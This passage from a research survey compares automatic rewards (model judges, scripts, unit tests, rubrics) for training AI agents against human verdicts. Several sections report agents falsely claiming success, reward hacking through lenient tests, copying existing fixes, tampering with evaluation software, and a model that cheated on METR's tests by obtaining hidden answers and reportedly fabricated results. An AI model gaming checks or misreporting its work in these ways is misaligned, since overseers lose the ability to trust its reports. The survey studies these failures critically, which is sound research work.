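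This makes it unlikely that the agent had learned only to exploit the judge. However, the result doesn't confirm the scores on the fixed tasks, since it comes from a different training run. It also depends on the person giving the instructions, who could adapt them to what each agent did well. And it provides little evidence about tasks that don't advance the game, where the judge's mistakes could do more damage without anyone noticing.

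DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* describes the agent as improving without human demonstrations or intervention. This is true of the agent's practice in ASKA, but people had provided the original gameplay recordings and the preferences used to calibrate the judge.

The team repeated the method in worlds created by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes from text or images. After training in urban scenes, the agent scored higher on most tasks in natural scenes it had never practised in. This is evidence that what it learned carried over, but a habit that Gemini wrongly rewards could carry over too. The generated scenes have no technology tree against which to check Gemini's scores.

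In *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured final success separately from the reward. They used Craftax, a game environment for testing agents. When an agent fails, a language model suggests other instructions that the attempt did carry out. The agent's reward then depends on how closely a numerical representation of its behaviour matches that of the instruction. They measured success on the game's original instructions, which correspond to its built-in achievements, and their agent did better than the comparison agents on nearly all of them. This design is safer, but it needs a game that already has a list of goals.

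### What a blind human rating would add

For tasks without such a list, people can provide the separate measure. They would watch the original agent, the improved agent and experienced players attempt the same ASKA tasks, in random order and without knowing who was playing. They would mark each attempt as a success or failure, and the researchers would compare these judgments with Gemini's scores.

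The scores in the SIMA 2 paper do not show whether Gemini's false-positive rate rose during training, which would be the most useful result. Suppose Gemini passes 25% of the original agent's attempts and 90% of the improved agent's. If human raters pass 25% and 85%, Gemini has remained reliable and nearly all the improvement is real. If they pass 25% and 50%, the agent has still improved, but at least 40 of every 90 successes that Gemini reports are false, and further training could widen the gap between Gemini's pass rate and the raters'.

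Blind ratings would also test the threshold of 50 and make the comparison with human players fairer, since the raters would judge the agent and the humans by the same standard. The team had already used five human raters per video in six other games. It had also written screen checks for ASKA, which could have independently tested tasks such as opening a menu. The published curves for the fixed tasks use only Gemini's scores.

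Agents can fool human raters too, as the robot did by holding its gripper in front of the camera instead of grasping the object. But the agent in ASKA had not trained on the raters' judgments, so it would have had less opportunity to learn which mistakes they tended to make.

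## Computer-use agents: end-state scripts, model judges and human verdicts

A computer-use agent operates a browser or desktop as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Its work leaves files, web pages and database entries that a program can read, so researchers have written automatic checks for hundreds of realistic tasks. Several groups have also asked people to judge recordings of these agents, so human verdicts can be compared with automatic ones, a comparison that is missing for SIMA 2 in ASKA.

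### What a script reads

An end-state script scores the result of a task, regardless of how the agent got there. In OSWorld, a widely used benchmark of desktop tasks, each task has a prepared starting state, an instruction and a checking function. When the agent stops, the function typically reads a file or the output of a command and returns a score between 0 and 1. WebArena, a benchmark that uses self-hosted websites such as a shop and a forum, checks the agent's answer, the address of the last page or the contents of a page. In training, the score can serve as the reward.

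Scripts can read facts that never appear on the screen. *CUARewardBench* (Lin, Tan et al., 2025) describes an agent that correctly used GIMP, an image editor, to compress a picture to under 600 KB. The screenshots didn't show the file's size, so a model judging from them had no evidence of success, whereas a script can look up the size directly.

Scripts also reject correct results. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent fails if it replies with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, because the script accepts only the park's name.

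The opposite error happens when the script checks only for the requested result and misses unwanted changes. If a user asks for one box of cereal and the script searches the shop's database for an order that contains it, an agent that also buys three unrelated products gets full reward. To catch this, the programmer would have to list everything that should stay the same, including other orders, the delivery address and the saved cards.

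Lasting damage of this kind seems to be rare, at least in the recordings that Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected for *OSReward*. Among 440 successful attempts, annotators found one with a lasting, unwanted effect and 59 with small missteps that the agent reversed or that hardly mattered. However, training an agent on a reward that ignores side effects does nothing to keep them rare. Model judges may not solve this problem. When Lù and colleagues asked a judge based on GPT-4o mini to flag side effects, only about 7% of its flags were right.

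Scripts also need maintenance. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a script may stop working when an application changes version, and that a stored answer to "who is the company's CEO?" becomes wrong when the company appoints a new one. OSWorld's maintainers have had to fix checks after users reported errors.

*CUA-Gym* (2026), which offers 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, tries to reduce the human effort of writing scripts by having AI agents write them. The agents revise each script until it can tell the starting state from a correct final state. This test catches scripts that reward doing nothing or reject the intended solution. It doesn't show whether a script accepts other valid solutions or detects extra purchases.

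### Three collections of human verdicts

Researchers need human verdicts to measure how often scripts and model judges are wrong. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 attempts at web tasks by agents based on four language models. Six web-agent researchers judged the attempts and discussed disagreements until they reached a clear answer. A second annotator reviewed the GPT-4o agent's attempts on WebArena and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

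Lin and colleagues used 272 attempts at OSWorld tasks, 139 of them successful. They had people label the attempts even though OSWorld already had scripts to grade these tasks, partly because they considered human labels more reliable. Their annotators also applied a broader standard, counting an attempt as a failure if the agent made an unrequested change that somebody would have to undo. The paper describes the annotation as expert but doesn't explain how the annotators settled disagreements. It also doesn't report how often the existing scripts matched the new labels, which would have directly tested the scripts on desktop tasks.

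Sun and colleagues put the most work into their labels. They recorded new attempts on the web, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, and six computer science graduate students labelled them after trying out the applications. Three students judged each attempt independently and wrote down their reasons. All three agreed on 75% of the 1,128 attempts, and two senior researchers reviewed the recordings of the rest together and decided. The team discarded 109 attempts with quality problems and kept 1,019. Labelling and review took about 800 hours, or about 47 minutes for each attempt kept.

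Under their strict standard, which few scripts could enforce, an agent failed if it gave a correct answer from memory without finding or checking it on the computer.

The table gives precision (the share of accepted attempts that succeeded) and recall (the share of successful attempts that the judge accepted). Precision depends partly on how often the agents succeed, so the columns aren't directly comparable.

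| | Lù and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,302 | 272 | 1,019 |
| Annotators | Six web-agent researchers | Described as experts | Six graduate students |
| Disagreements | Discussion | Not reported | Two senior reviewers |
| Scripts: precision, recall | 83.8%, 55.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| A leading model judge: precision, recall | 69.8%, 83.1% (GPT-4o) | 82.9%, 77.0% (GLM-4.5V) | about 86%, 91.1% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

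Sun and colleagues report recall on successes and on failures, but not precision. The 86% precision follows from their figures because Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 91.1% of the 440 successes (about 401) and 11.1% of the 579 failures (about 64).

### Strict scripts and lenient judges

On web tasks, the scripts missed 44% of the successes, while the GPT-4o judge missed 17% but counted many more failures as successes. The GPT-4o agent's success rate on WebArena was 42.3% according to experts, 25.6% according to the scripts and 50.0% according to the GPT-4o judge. The scripts also ranked an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, above the GPT-4o agent, while the experts ranked the GPT-4o agent higher.

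The results behind these averages differ widely between benchmarks. Scripts had a precision of 100% on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in business software, but 25% on AssistantBench, which uses live websites. The reliability of a scripted reward therefore depends heavily on the task and on how well the script was written.

Model judges have improved since then. On Sun and colleagues' recordings, GPT-4o accepted 31% of the failures as successes, which implies a precision of about 70%, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 11%. The cheaper open models were often much worse. Qwen3-VL-30B, for example, accepted more than half of the failures.

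The best results also depend on how difficult the recordings are. Sun and colleagues selected 284 hard cases, mostly ones their annotators had disagreed on. On these, Claude Opus 4.8's balanced accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 90.0% on the full set. GPT-4o caught only 17% of the failures.

People also find such cases hard to judge. Wan and colleagues tested judges on 278 tasks, chosen because an earlier version of their own judge gave uncertain verdicts on them. Measured against the final human labels, a human expert had 80.3% precision and 84.1% recall. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, had higher precision (87.2%) but much lower recall (70.3%). *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a model-based verifier that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. This is a good result, but agreement between people can be a low standard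 when recordings are ambiguous.

When a script and a model judge disagree, the script may be wrong. Sun and colleagues found that even the best judges disagreed with existing benchmarks' scripts on about a quarter of desktop attempts, and they attribute the gap to lenient judges. Wan and colleagues had people re-examine 71 attempts, out of about 1,000, on which a script and a Codex judge gave opposite verdicts. Without knowing which verdict was which, the people sided with the judge more often. Some of the "false positives" in comparisons with scripts are therefore probably successes that the script rejected.

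### Unfinished tasks

Model judges are too lenient, even when measured against careful human labels. The 27 models that Sun and colleagues tested wrongly accepted about three failures for every success they wrongly rejected, and the strongest judges wrongly accepted about two. In two thirds of all errors, the judge accepted a task that the agent had left incomplete. This was the most common error for every model.

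In an example from Lù and colleagues, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the GPT-4o judge concluded that the agent had bought it. In another case, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

An agent that describes its own work is in effect giving evidence in its own favour. In training, this would invite reward hacking, because the agent could learn to write more confident endings without doing the task any better. This differs from the habits that the Playhouse or Reddit reward models could encourage, because here the agent's text is directly about the question the judge has to answer.

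Lin and colleagues looked at why errors happen. They sorted 53 mistakes by GLM-4.5V, the best single model in their tests:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning from correct observations | 35.8% |
| Misreading the screen | 30.2% |
| Misunderstanding what the agent did | 17.0% |
| Not knowing how the software works | 15.1% |
| Evidence not visible in the screenshots | 1.9% |

In one misreading, an agent had to strike through a line of text but missed the last few characters, and the judge failed to detect the error. In a case of missing knowledge, an agent magnified the whole screen when the user wanted larger text, and the judge didn't account for Ubuntu having separate settings for the two.

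Lin and colleagues reduced the errors by accepting a verdict only when three judgements, from two models and two prompts, agreed. Precision rose to 89.8%, but this method identified only 56.8% of successes and gave no verdict on many attempts. Lin and colleagues argue that collecting more attempts during training can make up for the missing verdicts. They had not tested this, and they warn that the discarded attempts may be the most useful.

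### Every step or only the end

Judges are more accurate when they have a full text record of the attempt, but they don't need a screenshot of every step. Sun and colleagues normally gave each judge the last five screenshots and the agent's written thoughts and actions from the whole attempt. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen changed accuracy by only two or three percentage points, with no clear trend. Removing the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Removing only the agent's thoughts lowered it by 1.8 points, so most of the useful information was in the actions.

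The text that helps a judge follow a long task also contains the claims that mislead it. For training, showing the judge the agent's actions but not its thoughts seems a sensible compromise, since this reduces accuracy only slightly and gives the agent less opportunity to persuade the judge. The judge would still need to see the final answer whenever the user asked a question.

Giving a judge more screenshots can make it less accurate. When Wan and colleagues gave a judge the one screenshot that decided the verdict and then added others from the same attempt, its accuracy, measured by the F1 score, fell with each addition. Adding the same amount of meaningless image data had no such effect, so the problem was apparently competition from similar-looking screenshots rather than the length of the input. Lù and colleagues saw a smaller effect of the same kind when they gave GPT-4o mini both the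 final screenshot and the text structure of the page. Its F1 score was 70.6%, compared with 70.8% for the screenshot alone and 71.7% for the text alone.

Wan and colleagues' judge therefore works in two stages. It first writes a short description of each step. It then reads these descriptions, picks a screenshot that might settle whether the agent succeeded, and checks it with a specific question, repeating this up to eight times before giving a verdict. With the same underlying model, Qwen3-VL-8B, this procedure raised recall on the hard tasks to 96.4%, compared with 62.1% for CUAJudge, which reads many screenshots at once. But precision fell from 72.0% to 56.6%, so the procedure alone made the judge more lenient. After training on examples from larger models, their 9-billion-parameter judge reached 68.6% precision and 80.8% recall.

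### Training on a judge's verdicts

A modest training run needs more verdicts than people could reasonably give. Sun and colleagues give the example of a run with 200 updates, each with 16 tasks and 16 attempts per task, which needs 51,200 verdicts. They estimate that these would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with a small judge they trained. Their annotators spent around 14 minutes per label, including the later review, so judging the same run by hand would take about 12,000 hours.

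In *STEVE*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to compare the screen before and after each action and label the action correct or incorrect. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained on these labels achieved leading results in WinAgentArena, a live Windows environment.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, used a simpler judge in reinforcement learning. Qwen2-VL-7B saw only the instruction and the final screenshot and answered whether the agent had completed the task. On separate tasks with known outcomes, the researchers measured how often this judge was wrong. They then adjusted the reward:

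$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

Here $\tilde r$ is 1 if the judge accepts the attempt and 0 if it doesn't, $e_-$ is the share of failures it accepts, and $e_+$ is the share of successes it rejects. Suppose it accepts 20% of failures and rejects 10% of successes. An accepted attempt then gets a reward of 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7, or −0.29. The average reward is 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29, or 0, for failures and 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29, or 1, for successes, the same as a perfect judge would give.

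With separate agents for each operating system, success rose from 8.4% to 20.3% on macOSWorld, from 33.1% to 44.2% on Windows Agent Arena and from 28.3% to 43.2% on OSWorld. The average gain was 12.6 percentage points, 5.1 more than with the judge's uncorrected verdicts.

These are useful gains from a weak judge, but the correction doesn't distinguish false successes from real ones, because every accepted attempt on the same system earns the same reward. The corrected reward is right on average only while the judge's error rates match those on the calibration tasks. If the agent learns to leave the screen looking finished, the judge will accept more failures and the formula will undercorrect. It is also unclear why the correction helped as much as it did, since it only rescales and shifts the reward. One possibility is that the agent learns faster when a rejected attempt earns a negative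 reward instead of zero.

Unlike Sumyk and Kosovan, Wan and colleagues also trained agents on rewards from scripts. They believe their study is the first to replace a benchmark's own scripts with a model judge and compare the two in training. They trained agents on OSWorld tasks in the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and the operating system itself, with 12 to 24 training and test tasks in each area. They started from two models and, for each, changed only the reward. They used OSWorld's scripts to measure success on the test tasks, which the agents hadn't practised.

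| Reward in training | Test success, starting from UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Test success, starting from Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's scripts | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| Wan and colleagues' judge | 28.0% | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis, another model judge | 22.5% | 25.6% |

Agents trained with the new judge scored 3.3 points higher on average than agents trained with the scripts, with a standard error of 1.15. Nearly all of the evidence for this lead comes from UI-TARS. The 1.5-point lead with Qwen3-VL-8B could easily be chance by the same estimate of noise, which is based on only three pairs of repeated runs. The scores are averages over tests taken throughout training, so an agent can score higher by learning quickly as well as by ending up better.

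The result is more convincing because the final measurement used scripts, which should have favoured the agents trained on scripts. Those agents did do better on the training tasks. With Qwen3-VL-8B, they succeeded on 56.2% of them, compared with 48.9% for agents trained on the new judge. With so few training tasks, the script-trained agents may have learned what each script accepted without learning much that carried over to new tasks.

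The content of the reward offers another explanation. The new judge scores the whole attempt and also every step, and the reward for attempt i combines the two:

$$R_i=S_i+\frac{2}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i}s_{i,k}$$

where $S_i$ is the score for the attempt, $s_{i,k}$ the score for step k and $N_i$ the number of steps. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those with above-average rewards. When all of them fail, the judge can still rank a near miss above a hopeless attempt, which a pass-or-fail script can't. Its advantage may therefore come from finer grading rather than from more accurate verdicts. Training an agent on the same judge with its scores reduced to pass or fail would help to separate the two.

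People set the standard for this reward but did very little of the judging. One person scored about 20 attempts to help tune the judge's instructions, and a rubric written by people determined the value of each kind of step. Larger models produced the examples used to train the small judge. A fuller test would also have people watch the trained agents, because a script that rejects valid solutions could undercount any agent's successes.

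With Qwen3-VL-8B, the other two judges did about five points worse than the scripts, so replacing a script with a model is not in itself an improvement. Precision on recordings would not have been enough to choose the right judge. On the 278 hard tasks, CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B had slightly higher precision than the new judge but missed 38% of the successes, compared with 19% for the new judge. If the version of CUAJudge used in training behaved similarly, it withheld reward from many successful attempts.

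## Software agents: unit tests against maintainers' judgement

A unit test is a short program that checks whether one part of a piece of software produces the expected result. Most large software projects already have many unit tests, which researchers can use as an automatic reward for software agents. Like the end-state scripts for desktop tasks, unit tests check only the result. A project's maintainers judge the same kind of work when they read each proposed change, called a pull request, before merging it into the code.

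### How tests become a reward

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its problems from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. An issue is a bug report or a request for a new feature. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, two sets of hidden tests decide whether the agent has succeeded. Tests in the first set, F, fail on the old code and pass once somebody has fixed the issue. Tests in the second set, P, pass both before and after the fix, and detect damage to the rest of the program. Used as a reward, they give

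$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every test in } F \text{ and } P \text{ passes}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A change that passes 25 of 26 tests therefore earns no more than an empty file would.

Developers produce such tasks in bulk for training. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the developers of the Qwen models reward coding agents. To make a task, a program takes a merged pull request, separates the fix from its tests and restores the code to its earlier state. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the original fix. This check doesn't show whether the tests accept other correct solutions or reject wrong ones, and neither does the similar check that *CUA-Gym* applies to its desktop scripts.

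Tests also don't cover much of what maintainers care about. METR's *Research Update* (2025), by an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives an example from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library. An agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The result passed all 26 tests and did the same thing as the maintainers' version, but it had problems that would not have affected a reward based on those tests. The code was longer than the maintainers', included redundant checks and didn't use an existing function that would have done part of the work. The agent also wrote too few tests of its own and left out important documentation.

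Another task in the same library was to write a function that performs an operation on every element of an array. The agent's version skipped empty positions and returned the array, while the human version processed every position and returned nothing. No test covered either difference, and METR's reviewer wasn't sure which behaviour was right. Unrequested edits elsewhere in the code don't affect the reward either, unless they make one of the tests in P fail.

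### A first review by METR's staff

The two tasks above come from a set of 18, of which 15 were from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis, a Python testing library. Each had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 tasks and judged that a maintainer could not merge any of these attempts without changes.

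| Problem | Passed the tests (4 changes) | Failed the tests (11 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests written | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other problems of code quality | 2 | 7 |

Except for the one in the first row, the problems were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed. Only four changes passed, so this is weak evidence that the tests measured one aspect of the work and hardly anything about the rest. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a change that had passed, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole task.

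The reviewers weren't maintainers of either project, and they knew that an agent had written the code. Both projects are large and strict about documentation and formatting. A small project might have accepted some of these changes, and explicitly reminding the agent to write documentation might have prevented one of the most common faults.

### Maintainers review 296 changes

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), addressed most of these weaknesses. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human experts had screened. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet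 4.5, and 265 of the changes had passed the hidden tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that had been merged into the same projects years before. They knew that people had written some of the changes under review, but not which ones. The blinding was imperfect because a maintainer could recognise a change already in the project or guess from the style that a model had written the code.

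Maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, all of which had originally been merged, so about a third of the verdicts went against the original decision. Maintainers judged the average human-written change to be 90% of the way to acceptable, so the rejected changes were seldom hopeless. Standards may have changed since the original merge, and maintainers may disagree about the final details.

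METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% would count as 50%. The models' adjusted rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and satisfied a maintainer on about 23%. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 40% of the changes that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human-written ones.

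The adjustment assumes that maintainers, who turn down a third of sound human changes, would turn down the same share of sound agent changes. If they accepted some human changes because they recognised them, the 68% acceptance rate for human changes is too high and METR's adjusted gap is too wide. The human authors could also revise their work after reviewers' comments before the original merge, while the agents had a single attempt. METR says it isn't claiming the models were incapable of better work.

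Other choices favoured the agents. The maintainers ignored missing tests, the most common fault among test-passing changes in the 2025 study, and METR removed leftover debugging files before the review.

Maintainers rejected changes for functional faults as well as style. They could record that the code was verbose or broke the project's conventions, that the change damaged other code, or that it did not properly fix the issue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its changes passed without properly fixing the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in this respect.

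The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so pytest's larger gap may reflect unusually lenient tests or an unusually strict maintainer. METR is less sure of its finding that maintainers' acceptance rose more slowly than test scores from one model to the next, because the difference disappears when the comparison includes only the leading model of each period. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research posts, includes no repeat of the comparison up to November 2026.

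### Tests that reject correct changes

The maintainers rarely found the opposite error, a valid fix that the tests had rejected. They reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found such a fix on only one issue. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many more faulty tests because it examined tasks that models kept failing.

From the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the company picked 138 that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The review found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, requiring details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. In 18.8%, they were too wide, checking for things not specified in the problem description. A further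 5.1% had other faults.

One narrow test concerned pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue asked for diagrams that use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original author added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. The issue never mentions that name, so a solution that produces correct diagrams with a differently named function gets zero. One wide test comes from the mathematics library SymPy, where a single pull request fixed three issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

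The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because models are more likely to fail flawed problems. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed, which is more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had estimated. This is also a poor result for human screening, because three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems to create SWE-bench Verified, and removing unfair tests was one of their main tasks.

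A change that fails a flawed test may still be wrong, which is another reason why METR could find so few wrongly rejected changes. But narrow tests favour a model that remembers the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. On one of these, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention, and correctly identified the software release it belonged to. If such a test supplied the reward, training would reinforce recall of the published code over an equally good alternative.

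OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. Nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks in the same depth, so some of those may be broken too.

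Some of these tasks have low-coverage tests, which let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents' review in 4.1%. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% are broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the original code. A high score can therefore reflect both wrong fixes that passed and correct fixes that failed.

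### Tests that accept wrong changes

Lenient tests are harder to find because people rarely investigate solutions that pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for them by asking a language model to write changes that pass the tests without fixing the issue, then running each passing change and the original fix on the same inputs and comparing the results.

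With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests for 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified accepted a change that behaved differently from the original fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The tests were the same in both cases, so a test suite that looks sound against one model may accept many such changes from the next. Different behaviour isn't always wrong, but on 21.8% of tasks the stronger model's changes differed from the fix on an input that the issue described, which is much better evidence of an error.

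The attacker was trying to cheat and had seen part of the original fix, so these rates show what is possible rather than how often an ordinary agent would pass with a wrong change.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: three estimates from the same attempts

A model that looks for such gaps unprompted can make an automatic score almost meaningless. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR treated cheating. In the earlier maintainer study, the time horizon depended on who or what judged the work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers.

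METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some attempts, for example, the model obtained hidden information about the expected answer.

| Treatment of attempts with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
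|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The last row shows the estimate from the automatic scores alone, without checking how the model obtained them. It is at least 24 times the first estimate, which follows METR's standard method. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts in which METR found cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. Counting them as failures gives a definite answer, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, and any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. METR adds that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

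OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, but METR reports that it did not change its conclusions as a result. According to R&D World, OpenAI admitted in the model's system card, its published safety report, that the model had sometimes cheated and made up research results.

### Training on test results

The studies by METR and OpenAI evaluate finished models, so they show where a reward based on tests would be wrong, but not what an agent would learn from it. Evidence from training is more limited, and much of it comes from developers.

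*The Verification Horizon* describes an attempt to remove bad tasks before training. An AI agent explored each task's code and judged whether the instruction was clear and whether the tests matched it. Measured against human labels, the agent was better at judging clarity (F1 scores between 91% and 95%) than at judging whether the tests matched (75% to 81%), which requires working out what the tests cover. Bad tasks were much more common among those that no attempt had solved, in line with what OpenAI found among its hard problems. After reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks, a Qwen model did better on SWE-bench Pro and on a multilingual version of SWE-bench than after training without the filter, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. The final scores also came from tests, so they don't show whether the code was any more acceptable to maintainers.

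The same team reviewed its model's attempts on training tasks for behaviour that could lead to reward hacking. The team had already removed later versions of the code from the projects' histories and cut off internet access where tasks didn't need it. The pass rate was 60.0% overall, 72.3% among the 4.3% of attempts in which the agent had retrieved material from an existing solution, and 41.5% among the 8.3% in which it had interfered with the evaluation software. These are correlations, and an agent may try to interfere mostly when it is already stuck. But copying solutions is more worrying here, since those attempts earned the reward more often than average. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports a similar problem in evaluation. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models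 copied fixes from the projects' histories.

The Qwen developers then added a monitor that watches how the agent reaches its solution. With the task filter and the monitor in place, the share of tasks that the agent solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three versions of SWE-bench, and the share it solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If these shares add up to the total pass rate, that rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, and someone who looked only at the test results would have concluded that the agent had got worse. The developers reported these figures themselves, and the figures depend on how well they could recognise hacking, since any hacking that the agent had learned to hide would be counted as clean.

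*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measured reward hacking more directly. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks chosen because an agent could hack them. They then evaluated the model on other tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so any pass shows that it followed the tests instead of the request. Some versions of the model had first gone through character training, which is meant to instil rules or values, but this did not prevent reward hacking. Because the training tasks were chosen to be hackable, the experiment can't show how much hacking ordinary training produces.

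Rajan examined more typical training data, the attempts that other researchers had used to fine-tune the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B. Those researchers had kept only attempts that passed the tests, so the tests served as a filter rather than as a reward in reinforcement learning. Of 873 such changes that were not identical to the original fix, 19.4% gave a different result from it on a case the issue described. A language model reviewed these and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and the share ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% in further reviews. For a second training set, the first review gave a share of 5.4%. No person labelled any of the cases, and models from one family wrote both the test inputs and the reviews.

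It isn't clear how much harm errors at this rate do. Rajan makes no claim about training, but he cites a preregistered experiment on short Python exercises in which leaky tests changed performance on unseen problems by only 0.20 points. He also cites studies in which models that had learned to hack in real coding environments went on to misbehave in other ways. Short exercises may offer fewer opportunities for hacking than a whole software project.

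None of these experiments used maintainers' verdicts as the reward. The Qwen developers use rubrics for web interfaces, where appearance matters and tests aren't enough, but a model does the judging instead of a maintainer. METR's four maintainers gave fewer than 350 verdicts in all, enough to show that passing the tests is a lower standard than acceptance by a maintainer, but far too few to train an agent to meet the higher standard.

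## Professional work: experts write the criteria and a model applies them

Rubrics can extend scarce expert judgement to a whole training run, because experts write the weighted criteria for a task once and a model judge applies them to every attempt. Rubrics differ in how much they leave to the judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, with which the judge grades several qualities on a scale, from atomic ones, which break the standard into yes-or-no statements. "Does the answer warn that ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding in people who take warfarin?" leaves much less to the judge than "Is the answer safe?" A judge without medical training could answer the first question, because the expert who wrote it supplied the medical knowledge.

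### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward for an answer $\hat y$ to a prompt x as

$$r(x,\hat y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where k is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion j, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight puts all questions on the same scale, however many criteria they have.

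Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The weights below are those Gunjal and colleagues gave to essential, important and optional criteria, and to "pitfalls" (mistakes to avoid).

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
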